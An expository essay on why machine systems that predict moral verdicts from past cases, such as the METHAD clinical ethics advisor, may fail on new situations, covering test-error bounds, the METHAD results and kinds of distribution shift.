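# The limits of predicting moral verdicts from past cases when the situation is new

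## How a machine predicts a moral verdict, and the argument that it fails on new situations

A moral machine is a computer system that gives verdicts or advice on what ought to be done. (The Moral Machine experiment, an online survey about self-driving cars, is unrelated to this usage.) Programmers can write moral rules into the system by hand, or they can have a program find a pattern in cases that people have already decided and apply it to new ones. Most of the debate has taken place in clinical ethics, where staff often have to decide for patients who cannot speak for themselves. Critics of the second method say it can fail when a patient's circumstances resemble none of the earlier cases, whereas a clinician would think the new case through afresh.

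This section concerns four kinds of system. Clinical ethics advisors recommend for or against a treatment in a disputed case. Meier, Hein and colleagues (2022) describe one called METHAD in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic*. Patient preference predictors estimate what an unconscious or confused patient would choose, an idea that Starke and Jox (2024), in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*, credit to Annette Rid and David Wendler a decade earlier. General moral-judgment models, such as Delphi, judge everyday conduct described in about a sentence. Chatbots built on large language models (programs trained on vast amounts of text) answer moral questions among many others. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human judgment on cases about patient autonomy, and *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations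 Across Large Language Models* (Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the advice varies between models.

### Two ways of extending past cases

Suppose a hospital regularly has to decide whether to respect or override a patient's refusal of treatment, and wants advice. It has notes on eight such patients. Someone has scored each patient's capacity to understand and reason about the decision, and the harm that going untreated would do, both from 0 to 10. The notes also give the verdict of the hospital's ethics committee, which advises staff on hard cases.

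| Past case | Capacity | Harm if untreated | Committee's verdict | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | respect | training |
| B | 8 | 9 | respect | training |
| C | 2 | 8 | override | training |
| D | 3 | 2 | respect | training |
| E | 1 | 6 | override | training |
| F | 5 | 9 | override | training |
| G | 7 | 4 | respect | testing |
| H | 4 | 6 | respect | testing |

Each row is a case, which consists of a situation's features and the verdict people gave on it. A feature is one recorded fact, here capacity or harm, and the verdict is the case's label. The program fits its pattern to cases A to F, the training set, and the hospital holds back G and H as a test set.

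A feverish, muddled man refuses an antibiotic drip, and staff score his capacity at 2 and the harm at 7. One way to get a verdict is to copy the label of the most similar past case. If the two scores are plotted as coordinates, case C is closest to him, one unit away, and its label is "override". Relying on a single neighbour is risky, though. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, asks the reader to imagine a hospital that diagnoses each patient by copying the diagnosis of the one earlier patient with the closest symptoms; most people would prefer a majority vote among several. For the feverish man, the three nearest cases are C, E and F, all labelled "override". Polling too many neighbours is no better. A vote of all six training cases counts the same labels for every patient, so it always ties three to three.

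The other way is to fit a formula to all the training cases at once. The programmer picks a general form, such as a weighted sum of the features with a cut-off, and the program searches for weights and a cut-off that reproduce the labels. Here a simple formula, "override when harm exceeds capacity by 3 or more", matches all six labels. In the man's case harm exceeds capacity by 5, so this method also gives "override". Once the program has found the formula, it no longer needs the cases.

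Lookup and formula are both forms of case-based prediction, which means giving a verdict on a new case by extending a pattern fitted to labelled past cases. Chen and Shah (2018), in *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction*, point out that decision trees and the methods built from them are also a kind of lookup. A decision tree sorts past cases into small groups by a series of questions about their features. A new case ends up in one of the groups, and the past cases already there determine the answer, so fitting the tree in effect settles which cases count as near. Lookup and formula also both depend on choices people made beforehand. People chose capacity and harm as the features to record, and they chose how to measure distance or what shape the formula should take. Chen and Shah warn that a poor choice of features or distance can make prediction impossible.

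### What a test score promises

A system's score on its training cases overstates how well it will do on new ones. Lookup with one neighbour gets every training case right, because each case is its own nearest neighbour. Systems are therefore scored on a separate test set, here G and H. The formula gives "respect" for both, which matches the committee. Lookup gets G right but H wrong, because H's nearest neighbour is C. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls splitting the data into training and test sets the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

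In symbols, a rule f takes the features x of a case and returns a verdict f(x). Write ℓ for a penalty of 1 when that verdict differs from the label y, and 0 when it agrees. The test error over n held-back cases is the average penalty:

test error = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The hospital cares about the expected error, the average penalty on patients it has yet to see. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which the test error is a fair estimate of the expected error. The test cases must have played no part in building the rule. They must be drawn independently from the distribution on which the hospital wants to know the expected error. There must also be enough of them.

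Seldin gives a bound that quantifies two of these conditions. If a hospital compares M candidate rules on n test cases, the chance that any of them has an expected error at least ε above its test error is at most M × e^(−2nε²). With one rule, 200 test cases and a margin of ten percentage points, the bound is under 2 percent. With the two test cases above and a margin of twenty points, it is 85 percent, so the formula's perfect score is very weak evidence of its accuracy. If the hospital tries fifty rules on the same 200 cases and keeps the best, the bound at the ten-point margin rises to about 92 percent, because one of the fifty may have scored well by luck.

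The bound depends entirely on the usual assumption that future cases come from the same distribution as the past ones. This distribution is the mix of situations, with their frequencies and verdicts, from which the past cases were drawn. It includes verdicts because features seldom settle the label completely. For example, the 2008 overview *Statistical Learning Theory* supposes that a person 1.70 metres tall might be male with a probability of only 0.6. Similarly, two patients who both score 4 and 6 may have received opposite verdicts from the same committee. According to *A Brief Introduction to Causal Inference in Machine Learning* (2024), the assumption allows a test score to estimate performance in use. Seldin warns that without it, the guarantees break down and the test error no longer estimates the quantity of interest.

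The assumption holds more or less by construction between the training set and the test set, since the programmer shuffles one collection of cases and splits it in two. Nothing guarantees it for the hospital's next patient, who is not drawn from that collection. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) describes the match as something that practitioners engineer where they can, and adds that if training cases and later cases had no overlap, one could conclude nothing about how the system would do. It may not even be clear whether the collection should represent this ward's patients or the whole country's, and *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) says that defining a good population is often tricky. Using the system can also spoil the match. In Seldin's example, a program predicts congestion on a network and so causes operators to reroute the traffic. Something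 similar would happen at a hospital whose staff stopped bringing easy cases to the committee because the machine now handled them. With chatbots it is harder even to ask whether the assumption holds, since their training text is so broad that, according to *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), the line between tasks inside and outside the training distribution has blurred.

Even where the assumption holds, the expected error is an average over all cases. If one patient in 200 is of some rare kind, a rule that gets every such patient wrong loses only half a percentage point of accuracy, and few hospitals would notice that in a test score.

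### Three things a system might predict

A high test score means that the machine's answers agree with the labels, so the score's value depends on where the labels came from. When pathologists label tissue images as healthy or cancerous, a fact about the tissue makes each label right or wrong. Meier and colleagues observe that labels in ethics are much harder to obtain, because ethical situations rarely have a solution that everyone would accept as correct. They considered court judgments, public surveys and the decisions of ethics committees. Court judgments depend partly on matters irrelevant to medical ethics, and surveys cannot convey the detail of a real case. They chose the committ
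ee decisions, while granting that these are not morally objective either.

A system could predict at least three different things about the feverish man. The first is what some person would say, and the most relevant person is the man himself. A patient preference predictor tries to predict whether he would accept the drip if he were lucid. (A model trained on public surveys also predicts what people would say, but those people are strangers to him.) The second is what an ethics committee would decide, which is METHAD's target. The third is what staff ought to do. These three answers can differ. He might, when lucid, refuse all antibiotics, while a committee that does not know this recommends the drip, and the committee might be mistaken. Hospitals have records of what people said or decided, but no set of cases labelled with the right answer as such, so a system trained on those records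 can match its labels perfectly and still repeat the errors of the people who supplied them.

### The doubts in the clinical literature

The fullest collection of objections to such systems in medicine is a 2023 review by Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues, *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?* They searched four databases in September 2022, about two months before ChatGPT was released, and analysed 24 articles and 20 commentaries. These publications discuss five tools, of which only METHAD existed in working form, and only for hypothetical cases. One article of the 44 publications was based on empirical research. The review therefore records the reasons scholars had given, and the reviewers chose not to grade those reasons for quality.

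Several of the reasons concern the individual patient. Biller-Andorno and Biller, quoted by Benzinger and colleagues, wrote that "even well-performing algorithms can be unreliable in individual cases", and that algorithms still have trouble with context and explanations. Sauerbrei and colleagues doubted that anyone could reduce ethical deliberation to a set of equations. Others feared for the patient's autonomy if correlations in the training data replaced deliberation and the machine inferred what the patient wanted from age, income or background alone. Kim worried that people's preferences change unpredictably, which limits every predictor.

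Not all of these objections are specific to new situations. Any system with an error rate above zero is unreliable in some individual cases, even familiar ones, and unstable preferences would be a problem even for a predictor with data on a million similar patients. The remarks about context are more relevant to new situations, and clinicians make similar ones in interviews. A urologist in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "One patient is not the same as another". In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, a participant described clinical judgment as combining what patients say, what they leave unsaid, how they look, and twenty years of seeing similar patients, and was sure that no algorithm would ever process all of it. Both studies were about AI in clinical care generally, not about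 machines that give moral advice. They also record what clinicians believe about their own judgment, which does not establish that those beliefs are true.

### The argument in numbered form

The part of this criticism that concerns new situations can be put as five premises and a conclusion.

1. The system answers by extending a pattern fitted to past cases.
2. Some real situations differ from all of those cases in a respect that matters morally.
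3. In those situations the past cases do not fix the right answer.
4. A clinician can reach a better answer there by reasoning about the case itself.
5. The system cannot do the same.

Therefore, in those situations, hospitals should prefer the clinician's judgment.

Premise 1 covers both lookup and formula. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* extends it to language models, arguing that they generate the most likely solution given their training data and only mimic rational thinking. This argument is also a version of premise 5.

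Premise 2 needs its last few words, which require the difference to bear on what staff should do, because every patient differs from every other in some way. Suppose a lucid woman refuses treatment for an infection that will spread through the ward if nobody treats it. Staff score her capacity at 9 and the harm to her at 6, and the formula gives "respect". None of the eight past cases involved danger to anyone but the patient. A critic would say that even if all eight verdicts are sound, they leave open how much danger to other people should count, which is what premise 3 asserts. This is a stronger claim than that the system will probably err, because it means that even if the system gave the right answer for her, the past cases would not be what made it right.

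"Judgment" here means reaching a verdict by weighing the reasons present in the case itself, as opposed to predicting what verdict others would give. Premise 4 has a long history. *Beyond the Algorithm* points to traditions in virtue ethics, care ethics and medical ethics which hold that medicine requires responding to the particular patient and cannot consist of applying rules mechanically. *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations* gives a reason why rules might not settle a case, which is that a clinician's duties have no fixed order of priority, so autonomy outweighs preventing harm in one case but not in another. It grants that deciding which duty prevails is often difficult, especially for staff without training in ethics. Premise 4 requires only that clinicians' reasoning about these particular patients does better than the extended pattern,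 not that clinicians are usually right or that they ignore experience (the participant in Jordan counted twenty years of it).

The meaning of "right" and "better" in premises 3 and 4 depends on what the machine is supposed to predict. If the target is what the patient would choose, the right answer is a fact about the patient, and a clinician does better by guessing it more often. If the target is a committee's decision, the right answer is whatever the committee decides, so a clinician who reasons well but reaches a different conclusion is wrong. Most critics seem to have the third target in mind, what staff ought to do, which is also the one where it is hardest to check who did better.

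The conclusion applies only to "those situations", so a hospital can act on it only if someone can tell which situations they are. If staff set the machine aside whenever a patient strikes them as special, they will also set it aside for many ordinary patients and lose any correct verdicts it would have given for them. The machine could instead decline to give a verdict and pass the case to a person, which is known as referral. To do so here, it would have to detect that the woman with the infection is unlike cases A to F, but her scores of 9 and 6 on the two features it has look unremarkable.

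## A clinical ethics program trained on 69 cases

The hospital with eight sets of notes was hypothetical, and few real programs could replace it as an example. When Meier and colleagues published METHAD in 2022, they knew of only one earlier attempt at an advisory program for clinical ethics, a prototype called MedEthEx that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen described in 2006. It handled only dilemmas in which a mentally competent patient refuses beneficial treatment and staff have to decide whether to accept the refusal or challenge it. The program extracted if-then rules from a small number of examples. GenEth, a successor from 2018, added a scenario about reminding patients to take their medication.

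Meier and colleagues wanted a program that could handle many types of dilemma, and they doubted that if-then rules would be enough. Such rules treat each consideration as true or false, but the considerations in a dispute over treatment come in degrees, and they interact in so many ways that the list of rules would become very long. A deep neural network can represent degrees and interactions, but it needs far more examples than a small team can collect and label by hand, and its users usually cannot tell what its internal parts stand for. The team therefore chose a fuzzy cognitive map, a small network in which people decide what every part stands for and a program works out how strongly the parts should affect one another.

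### Twenty questions about one patient

METHAD's moral content comes from *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* (1979), in which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles for medicine: beneficence (promote the patient's welfare), non-maleficence (do no harm), respect for the patient's autonomy, and justice (distribute health care fairly). The team chose this framework over its rivals because the same few considerations come up in every type of case and can readily be expressed as numbers.

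METHAD uses only the first three principles. It omits justice because that principle doesn't specify what makes a distribution fair, and philosophers and health systems disagree about the answer. Britain's National Health Service tries to get the most benefit from its budget and makes the resulting care available to everyone, while health care in the United States has traditionally left people responsible for protecting their own health. Guidelines for allocating intensive-care beds during the COVID-19 pandemic also differed widely between countries. Any formula for justice would have built one side of this dispute into the program. METHAD therefore considers each patient in isolation, and its users must decide for themselves whether, for example, a treatment costs too much.

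The team chose features that usually matter when ethics committees discuss a case. They settled on 20 questions, aiming to capture enough about each patient to avoid generic advice without overburdening the staff who fill in the form. Some questions concern the patient's present health and what would happen without the treatment, because an extra month of life matters much more to some patients than to others. For beneficence, staff enter how much the treatment might lengthen life or improve its quality, and how likely each gain is. A slider records whether the patient would prefer a longer life or a better one. For non-maleficence, staff enter the possible losses in length and quality of life, how likely each loss is, and how willing the patient is to take the risk.

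The questions on autonomy follow the order in which doctors normally look for a patient's wishes. Staff rate the patient's capacity to make decisions on four levels, from not capable to fully capable, and record whether the patient is of age. If capacity is impaired, they enter how well an advance directive (instructions the patient wrote earlier) fits the present decision, and how well any surrogate decision-maker knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows what the patient wants, the recommendation should rest on the expected benefits and harms alone.

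This form would describe the lucid woman with the spreading infection far more fully than two scores for capacity and harm would. But as Meier and colleagues present it, the form has no field for the danger to everyone else on the ward.

### How the map turns answers into a verdict

METHAD's map has 21 nodes and 54 weighted connections. Some nodes hold facts about the case, such as whether the patient is of age. Others hold broader concepts, such as beneficence, and one holds the final recommendation. The program presumably merges some of the twenty answers, such as the size of a gain and its likelihood, because the answers, three principles and recommendation would otherwise need 24 nodes. A positive weight means that an increase in one node raises another, as capacity raises autonomy, while a negative weight means that an increase lowers the other node, as a loss in quality of life lowers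 non-maleficence.

At each step, the program computes a new value for every node. It multiplies the value of each node that feeds into it by the weight of the connection, adds up the results, and uses an S-shaped function to squeeze the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

new value = S(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ)

Here a₁ to aₖ are the values of the feeding nodes and w₁ to wₖ are their weights. A common choice for S is S(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose, with invented weights, that capacity feeds the autonomy node with a weight of 0.9 and being of age feeds it with a weight of 0.6. For an adult with full capacity, the sum is 1.5 and the autonomy node's value is 0.82. For an adult with no capacity, the sum is 0.6 and the value is 0.65. The autonomy node also feeds other nodes, such as the one for following the patient's preference. The program repeats this step until the values settle, then takes the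 recommendation from the final value. A value near 0 is strongly against the treatment, a value near 1 is strongly for it, and any value of 0.5 or more counts as advice to treat.

On the project's website, *METHAD*, Meier, Hein and colleagues give the example of a ten-year-old with leukaemia. The parents have watched their child suffer the side effects of chemotherapy and want all treatment stopped, but the chemotherapy is highly effective and the prognosis is very promising. Staff would enter a high likelihood of a large gain in life expectancy, which raises the beneficence node, and enter the side effects as a loss in quality of life, which lowers the non-maleficence node. Because the child is under age, the child's own preference should carry less weight, and the weight of the parents' wish to stop should depend on how well they know what the child wants. After these influences spread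 through the map, the program recommends continuing treatment, as the human ethicists did.

### Where the weights and labels came from

The team set the 54 weights with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution, rather than by hand. The algorithm starts with a pool of random sets of weights, runs the training cases through the map with each set, and picks the sets whose outputs are closest to the labels. It combines these to make a new generation, with occasional random changes to keep the pool varied, and repeats until the results are good enough or stop improving. The ethicists can then read the weights off the map and check whether each has the sign and strength they would expect.

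Meier and colleagues took the dataset's 69 cases from seven published collections, because cases from their own hospital's committee might have reflected regional habits. They determined each case's feature values and gave it a label. Often they used the preferred solution suggested in the book as the label. Where the book had none, the institute's own ethicists specified what a clinical ethics committee would most likely decide.

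These labels are only indirect evidence of what ethics committees decide. A textbook's suggested solution may not match what a committee decided, and the ethicists' labels are predictions of what a committee would say. Strictly speaking, METHAD's scores measure agreement with the writers of the casebooks and with one team in Munich.

To get more out of a small collection, the team also added variations, which are copies of a case with a single value changed. Suppose an adult with full capacity asks for a promising operation and the label favours it. A copy in which the patient has no capacity would show the program whether capacity matters in those circumstances. A person has to label each copy separately.

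### What the scores measure

The team used two thirds of the cases for training and one third for testing, and did this with three different divisions. Because the genetic algorithm involves chance, they trained ten maps on each division and averaged the results. The maps agreed with the labels in 92 percent of training cases and 75 percent of test cases. On average, an output was 0.11 away from its label in training and 0.23 away in testing. An output that counts as an error can be closer to its label than one that counts as agreement. For example, an output of 0.45 is an error if the label is 0.6, but an output of 0.55 agrees with a label of 1.0.

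The genetic algorithm had more weights to adjust than cases to fit, since it trained on 46 cases, two thirds of the 69. A close match in training is therefore unsurprising. The test score is more informative, but it comes from only about 23 cases at a time. For a single rule and 23 test cases, the bound Seldin gives allows up to a 63 percent chance that the expected error is at least ten percentage points above the test error. The published breakdown also omits how many labels favour treatment, so readers cannot tell how well a program would have scored by always recommending it.

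Agreement varied a good deal between types of case.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Withholding or withdrawal of treatment | 14 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
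| Request or provision of futile treatment | 9 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Mental health | 3 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| All | 69 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

The four types with eleven or more cases all scored at least 0.75 in testing, and the three types with fewer than ten all scored below 0.7. This is consistent with the program needing several examples of a type to do well on it, but seven types are too few to be sure. The score for mental health was 0.27, worse than a coin toss. There were three mental health cases and three divisions of the data, so each map was trained on two of the cases and tested on the third. The score could come from one case that most maps got right and two that most got wrong, so it is weak evidence about mental health cases in general.

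The team stratified the divisions by case type, so the training and test sets contained the same share of each type. This is sensible when data are scarce, since an unlucky division could otherwise put all three mental health cases into the test set. It also means that no map was tested on a type of case missing from its training set. IEAI's *METHAD* (2024), a project page of the Munich institute that funded the work, describes the plan as testing on "new, but similar cases". The 75 percent measures performance on such cases and does not show how METHAD would do on a type of case missing from its data.

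To find out how well the program handles a new type of case, the team would have to hold back a whole type. They could train a map on the 58 cases outside the refusal category, test it on the 11 refusals, and then do the same for each of the other six types. Even this would probably overstate how well the program handles new types. The categories overlap, as Meier and colleagues point out, so some of the refusals would still resemble cases in the training set. The team also chose the 20 questions after looking at the whole range of committee discussions, whereas a type of case that nobody had foreseen might depend on something the form does not record.

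The variations cast some doubt even on the 75 percent. Meier and colleagues do not say whether the variations count among the 69 cases, or whether a case and its variations always went into the same set. If the program shuffled them like any other cases, each variation of a test case had about a two-in-three chance of landing in the training set. The map would then have trained on a patient who differed from the test patient in only one of 20 answers, making the test much easier. If the variations do count among the 69, there were also fewer than 69 separate patients. *A Fuzzy-Cognitive-Maps Approach to Decision-Making in Medical Ethics* (Hein, Meier and colleagues, 2022), the companion paper on the engineering, concludes that the map approximates the ethicists' answers "fairly well". That seems a reasonable description for cases close to the training data, however the variations were counted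 and divided.

### The patients who refused treatment

METHAD at first did badly on the one dilemma for which the Andersons and Armen had built MedEthEx. Textbooks often illustrate this dilemma with Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse blood transfusions on religious grounds. Most ethicists agree that staff must respect such a refusal from a fully competent patient, even if the patient will certainly die. METHAD's outputs for these patients were consistently 0.3 to 0.6 higher than the labels, erring toward treating them against their will. If a label was 0, the outputs would have been between 0.3 and 0.6, and those below the 0.5 threshold would have counted as correct, so a tally of right and wrong verdicts could have hidden part of the problem.

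The mix of training cases caused the problem. In many of them, the treatment was likely to extend life considerably, with a good quality of life and negligible side effects, and the label strongly favoured it. Meier (2026), in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas*, adds that patients usually want such treatments, so in the vast majority of cases respect for autonomy and medical benefit favoured the same decision. Too few cases involved a conflict between the two for the genetic algorithm to find weights that let a competent patient's refusal prevail. The form was adequate here, since it recorded both the patient's capacity and wishes.

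The team fixed the fault by adding more variations in which autonomy decides the outcome. On the project's website, Meier and colleagues show how METHAD then handles a competent patient who refuses a life-saving treatment. The output rises steeply at first, because the benefits are enormous and the risks minimal, then falls below the threshold as the effect of the patient's full decisional capacity spreads through the map. Refusal of treatment also has the best test score of any case type, 0.92, although the added variations may have contributed to that score if they are among the type's 11 cases.

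The ethicists could make this repair because they already knew the right answer. They found the error by comparing outputs with labels they trusted, and they used the same knowledge to choose and label the extra variations. Errors on competent refusal are unusually easy to repair this way because it is a standard textbook example and the law protects the patient's right to refuse. If the output were 0.4 too high for the first patient of some unforeseen type, nobody would have a label to compare it with or know which variations to add.

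A defender of METHAD could reply that an ethics committee can decide the first case of a new type and the team can then add it to the data. This would help later patients of that type once the data included enough examples to shift the weights. The first patient would benefit only if someone recognised that the case needed a committee. Meier and colleagues suggest that outputs near the middle of the scale can serve as a warning, because they mark borderline cases that deserve a closer look. The competent refusals give this idea some support, since with labels near 0 many of the wrong outputs would have fallen close to the middle. But the team had at least a few such refusals in its data, and a new type of case might just as easily produce a wrong output of 0.9.

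### Bias towards treatment, and other limits

Coin and Dubljević (2022) argue in *Using Algorithms to Make Ethical Judgements* that METHAD's design itself favours treatment. Beneficence and non-maleficence both assess outcomes, so consequences are counted twice, while fairness is left out. They also object that the scale has no neutral middle, so every output counts as a verdict for or against. The early failure on refusals did favour treatment, but the team traced it to the mix of cases and reports correcting it with further cases, which suggests that the choice of principles was not the main cause. The missing middle is a real defect, but it turns weak leanings in either direction into verdicts, and the rule favours treatment only when the output is exactly 0.5.

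The inputs are a more serious difficulty because many of the numbers on the form are matters of opinion. Coin and Dubljević point out that two nurses could describe the same patient differently and receive different advice. Meier and colleagues accept that some of the values are open to interpretation. Coin and Dubljević prefer their own model, in which people rate the agent, the deed and the consequences separately from −2 to +2, with 0 for missing information. The model's judgment is positive when all three ratings are positive and negative when all three are negative, and they would at first let machines decide only these clear cases. That would avoid many errors, but it would leave out most of the disputes that reach an ethics committee.

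Meier and colleagues acknowledge that METHAD advises only on whether to start, continue or withdraw a treatment, although people consult clinical ethicists about much else. They also say that it suits only settings where staff would accept guidance from Beauchamp and Childress's principles anyway, and that more robust advice would require hundreds of additional cases. Four years later, Meier called 75 percent agreement a good result for a pilot study but said that use in a clinic would require a much higher rate. The team never planned to let METHAD run unsupervised.

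Meier and colleagues also discuss omitted-variable bias, in which a program attributes the effect of an unrecorded factor to the recorded ones. If the form had no question about losses in quality of life, the program would learn to recommend any treatment that the patient consented to and that promised a large enough gain in life expectancy, even one that added a year of life but caused excruciating pain. They expect a machine to be inferior to human ethicists, at least at first, because it cannot consider "more exceptional peculiarities". They think only larger clinical trials will show whether special circumstances call for more questions on the form. A trial could reveal such a gap only if a patient with the relevant peculiarity took part and someone on the staff noticed that the advice didn't account for it.

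## What makes a situation new, and which gaps matter

Meier and colleagues describe real-life clinical cases as "highly unique", and any patient is unique if described in enough detail. The feverish, muddled man who refuses an antibiotic drip may be the only left-handed beekeeper the hospital has ever admitted, but that has no bearing on whether to respect his refusal. His left-handedness would matter if the dispute were about an operation that might leave him unable to use his left hand. Nobody can list the irrelevant facts once and for all, because which facts matter depends on the decision.

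A unique situation therefore satisfies premise 2 of the critics' argument only if it is new, meaning that it differs from every past case in a way that could change the right verdict.

### Why a million unseen profiles prove little

Critics could use a count to argue that new situations are everywhere. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible profiles (complete sets of answers). METHAD's 69 cases could cover at most 69 of them, or less than 0.007 percent. Many of METHAD's questions allow more than two answers, so the real share is even smaller.

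By this count almost every patient differs from all the past cases. The program may still predict their verdicts correctly, because a program can learn a regular pattern from few cases. For example, a weighted sum with a cut-off has only 21 numbers to estimate, the twenty weights and the cut-off. Sixty-nine varied cases may be enough for that, even though they leave over a million profiles unseen. If each profile's verdict were unrelated to those of similar profiles, the program would need a case for every profile.

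Deaths from pneumonia follow fairly regular patterns. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients would die from 46 features, such as age, temperature and blood tests. Even if every feature were a yes-or-no question, there would be about 70 trillion possible profiles, and the training set had only 9,847 patients. The model adds up a separate contribution for each feature, plus contributions for only 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs of features. On 4,352 patients held back from training, it reached an AUROC of 0.857. AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Random forests, which can fit much more complicated combinations of features, scored slightly lower, at 0.846.

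Moral verdicts may be less regular than deaths, since the weight of one consideration can depend on the others. But the dispute is then about how regular the verdicts are, which we cannot settle by counting unseen profiles.

### Gaps as differences between two distributions

The training distribution gives a probability to every pairing of features x with a verdict y. The situations that the system meets in use have a distribution of their own, and a distributional gap is any difference between the two. Both distributions can be split into two factors:

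P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how often each description x occurs, and P(y | x), read "the probability of y given x", is how often each verdict y goes with a given description. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical models degrade, defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. Concept shift is a change in P(y | x). The review also defines label shift, in which the outcomes become more or less common but the features typical of each outcome stay the same. Label shift suits diagnosis, where the disease produces the symptoms, better than it suits ethics, where a committee's verdict doesn't produce the patient's condition.

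Developers need to know which kind of shift they face before they correct for it. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites Roschewitz and colleagues, who found that if a covariate shift is mistaken for a change in how common a disease is, the correction can make the predicted probabilities less accurate.

The two factors cover only features that the system records and verdicts that it can give, so a full list of gaps also has to include facts missing from x and options missing from y. The table lists seven kinds of gap and their possible remedies. One remedy, reweighting, makes some past cases count more than others when the program fits its pattern.

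| Gap | What differs in use | More cases | Reweighting | A better model | Can the system detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare situation | P(x): a description with few past cases is more common | Closes it | Closes it if there are enough past cases | Helps | Usually |
| Outside the data | P(x) was zero for this description because a feature lies outside its past range | Only cases of the new kind help | No | Helps if the old pattern continues | Usually |
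| Unseen combination | P(x) was zero, although each feature value had occurred | Only cases with the combination help | No | Helps if the features combine regularly | Yes, along with many harmless profiles |
| Missing feature | The verdict depends on a fact z that is not in x | Only after someone adds z to the form | No | No | Rarely |
| New option | y can take a value that no past case had | Only after people have chosen it | No | Helps if the model scores options by their features | Only if someone enters the option |
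| Changed verdict | P(y given x) | Only newly labelled cases help | Only if some cases are recent | No | Not from the features |
| Pattern due to past practice | P(y given x), because staff act differently | Not if they come from the same practice | Only if some past patients received other care | Helps if the model separates care from condition | Not from the features |

### Rare situations, and what reweighting requires

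Self-driving cars are the standard example of the problem of rare cases. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, points out that crashes are rare in these systems' training data, so the software has few examples of the moments when its choice matters most. He adds that a morally charged crash may have no obviously correct answer to use as a label. Rarity also caused METHAD's early trouble with refusals by competent patients, because its training set had too few of them.

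Reweighting gives each past case a weight equal to the ratio of the two frequencies:

w(x) = P_use(x) / P_train(x)

Suppose competent refusals make up 2 percent of the training cases but 10 percent of the disputes at a hospital that treats many Jehovah's Witnesses. Each past refusal gets a weight of 5, and every other case gets a weight of about 0.92. The weighted collection matches the hospital's mix of cases, so the program can no longer score well by neglecting refusals.

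Counting some past cases more often works only if past cases of the same kind exist. In a collection of 69 cases, the 2 percent with a refusal amount to about one patient. Counting that patient five times gives the refusal more influence, but it also gives more influence to everything else about the patient, such as an unusually poor prognosis. If no past case involves a refusal, there is no case to count more often, and the weight cannot be calculated because its denominator, the share of past cases with a refusal, is zero.

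The hospital also has to know how common each kind of case will be among the patients the model serves. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) notes that methods of this sort assume access to samples from that population. When the first patient of a new kind arrives, the hospital has no past cases or samples of that kind. Other methods try to make a model robust without such samples, but the same paper cites a study in which several of the best of these did not improve predictions of death when researchers moved models between American hospitals.

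### Outside the data, and familiar facts in new combinations

The pneumonia data contain an accidental example of a region with no cases. Caruana and colleagues thought the model's curve for heart rate looked odd, because the risk hardly changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute. They found that the data had no recorded heart rates in that range. For 91 percent of patients the entry was 0, apparently because staff had not measured the heart rate or had assumed it was normal. If another hospital entered a measured rate of 75, the model would still return a risk, even though no patient's outcome supported it.

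The patients in those data were also all adults. For a ten-year-old, a program could extend the age curve downwards as a flat line or as a slope, and both would fit the adult data equally well. A better model can help only if the pattern continues beyond the data, and the past cases cannot confirm that it does. This gap is at least easy to detect, because a simple check can flag any value outside the range of the training set.

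In the third kind of gap, each fact is familiar and only the combination is new. In 2018, a self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across the road. People, bicycles and roads were all ordinary objects for such a system. But according to LaCroix, the software alternately classified her as a vehicle, a person and some other object, and could not treat a person walking with a bicycle as two separate things. It also did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk.

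A lucid seventeen-year-old might write a precise directive refusing further chemotherapy. METHAD's data include cases with minors and cases with advance directives. A formula that adds up contributions would add something for the precise directive, subtract something for the patient's age, and produce a score in the middle. A lawyer might object that a directive signed before the age of majority has no force in most jurisdictions, while an ethicist might object that a seventeen-year-old who has lived with the disease for years understands the choice as well as any adult. Neither would accept the sum, because both think that age changes how much the directive should count.

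A program can easily check whether a patient's profile has occurred before, but with a million possible profiles and 69 cases, it would flag almost every patient. A useful check would need a way to identify which new combinations could change the verdict.

### Facts and options that the description leaves out

For the lucid woman with the spreading infection, the missing feature z is the danger to the rest of the ward. If some past patients with scores like hers had been infectious and others not, the committee's verdicts on them would have conflicted more than usual, and developers might have found traces of the missing feature in that conflict. If none of the past patients were infectious, the data contain no trace of it. This gap is closely related to what the psychologist Paul Meehl called broken-leg cases, in which one rare, decisive fact overrides a normally reliable statistical prediction.

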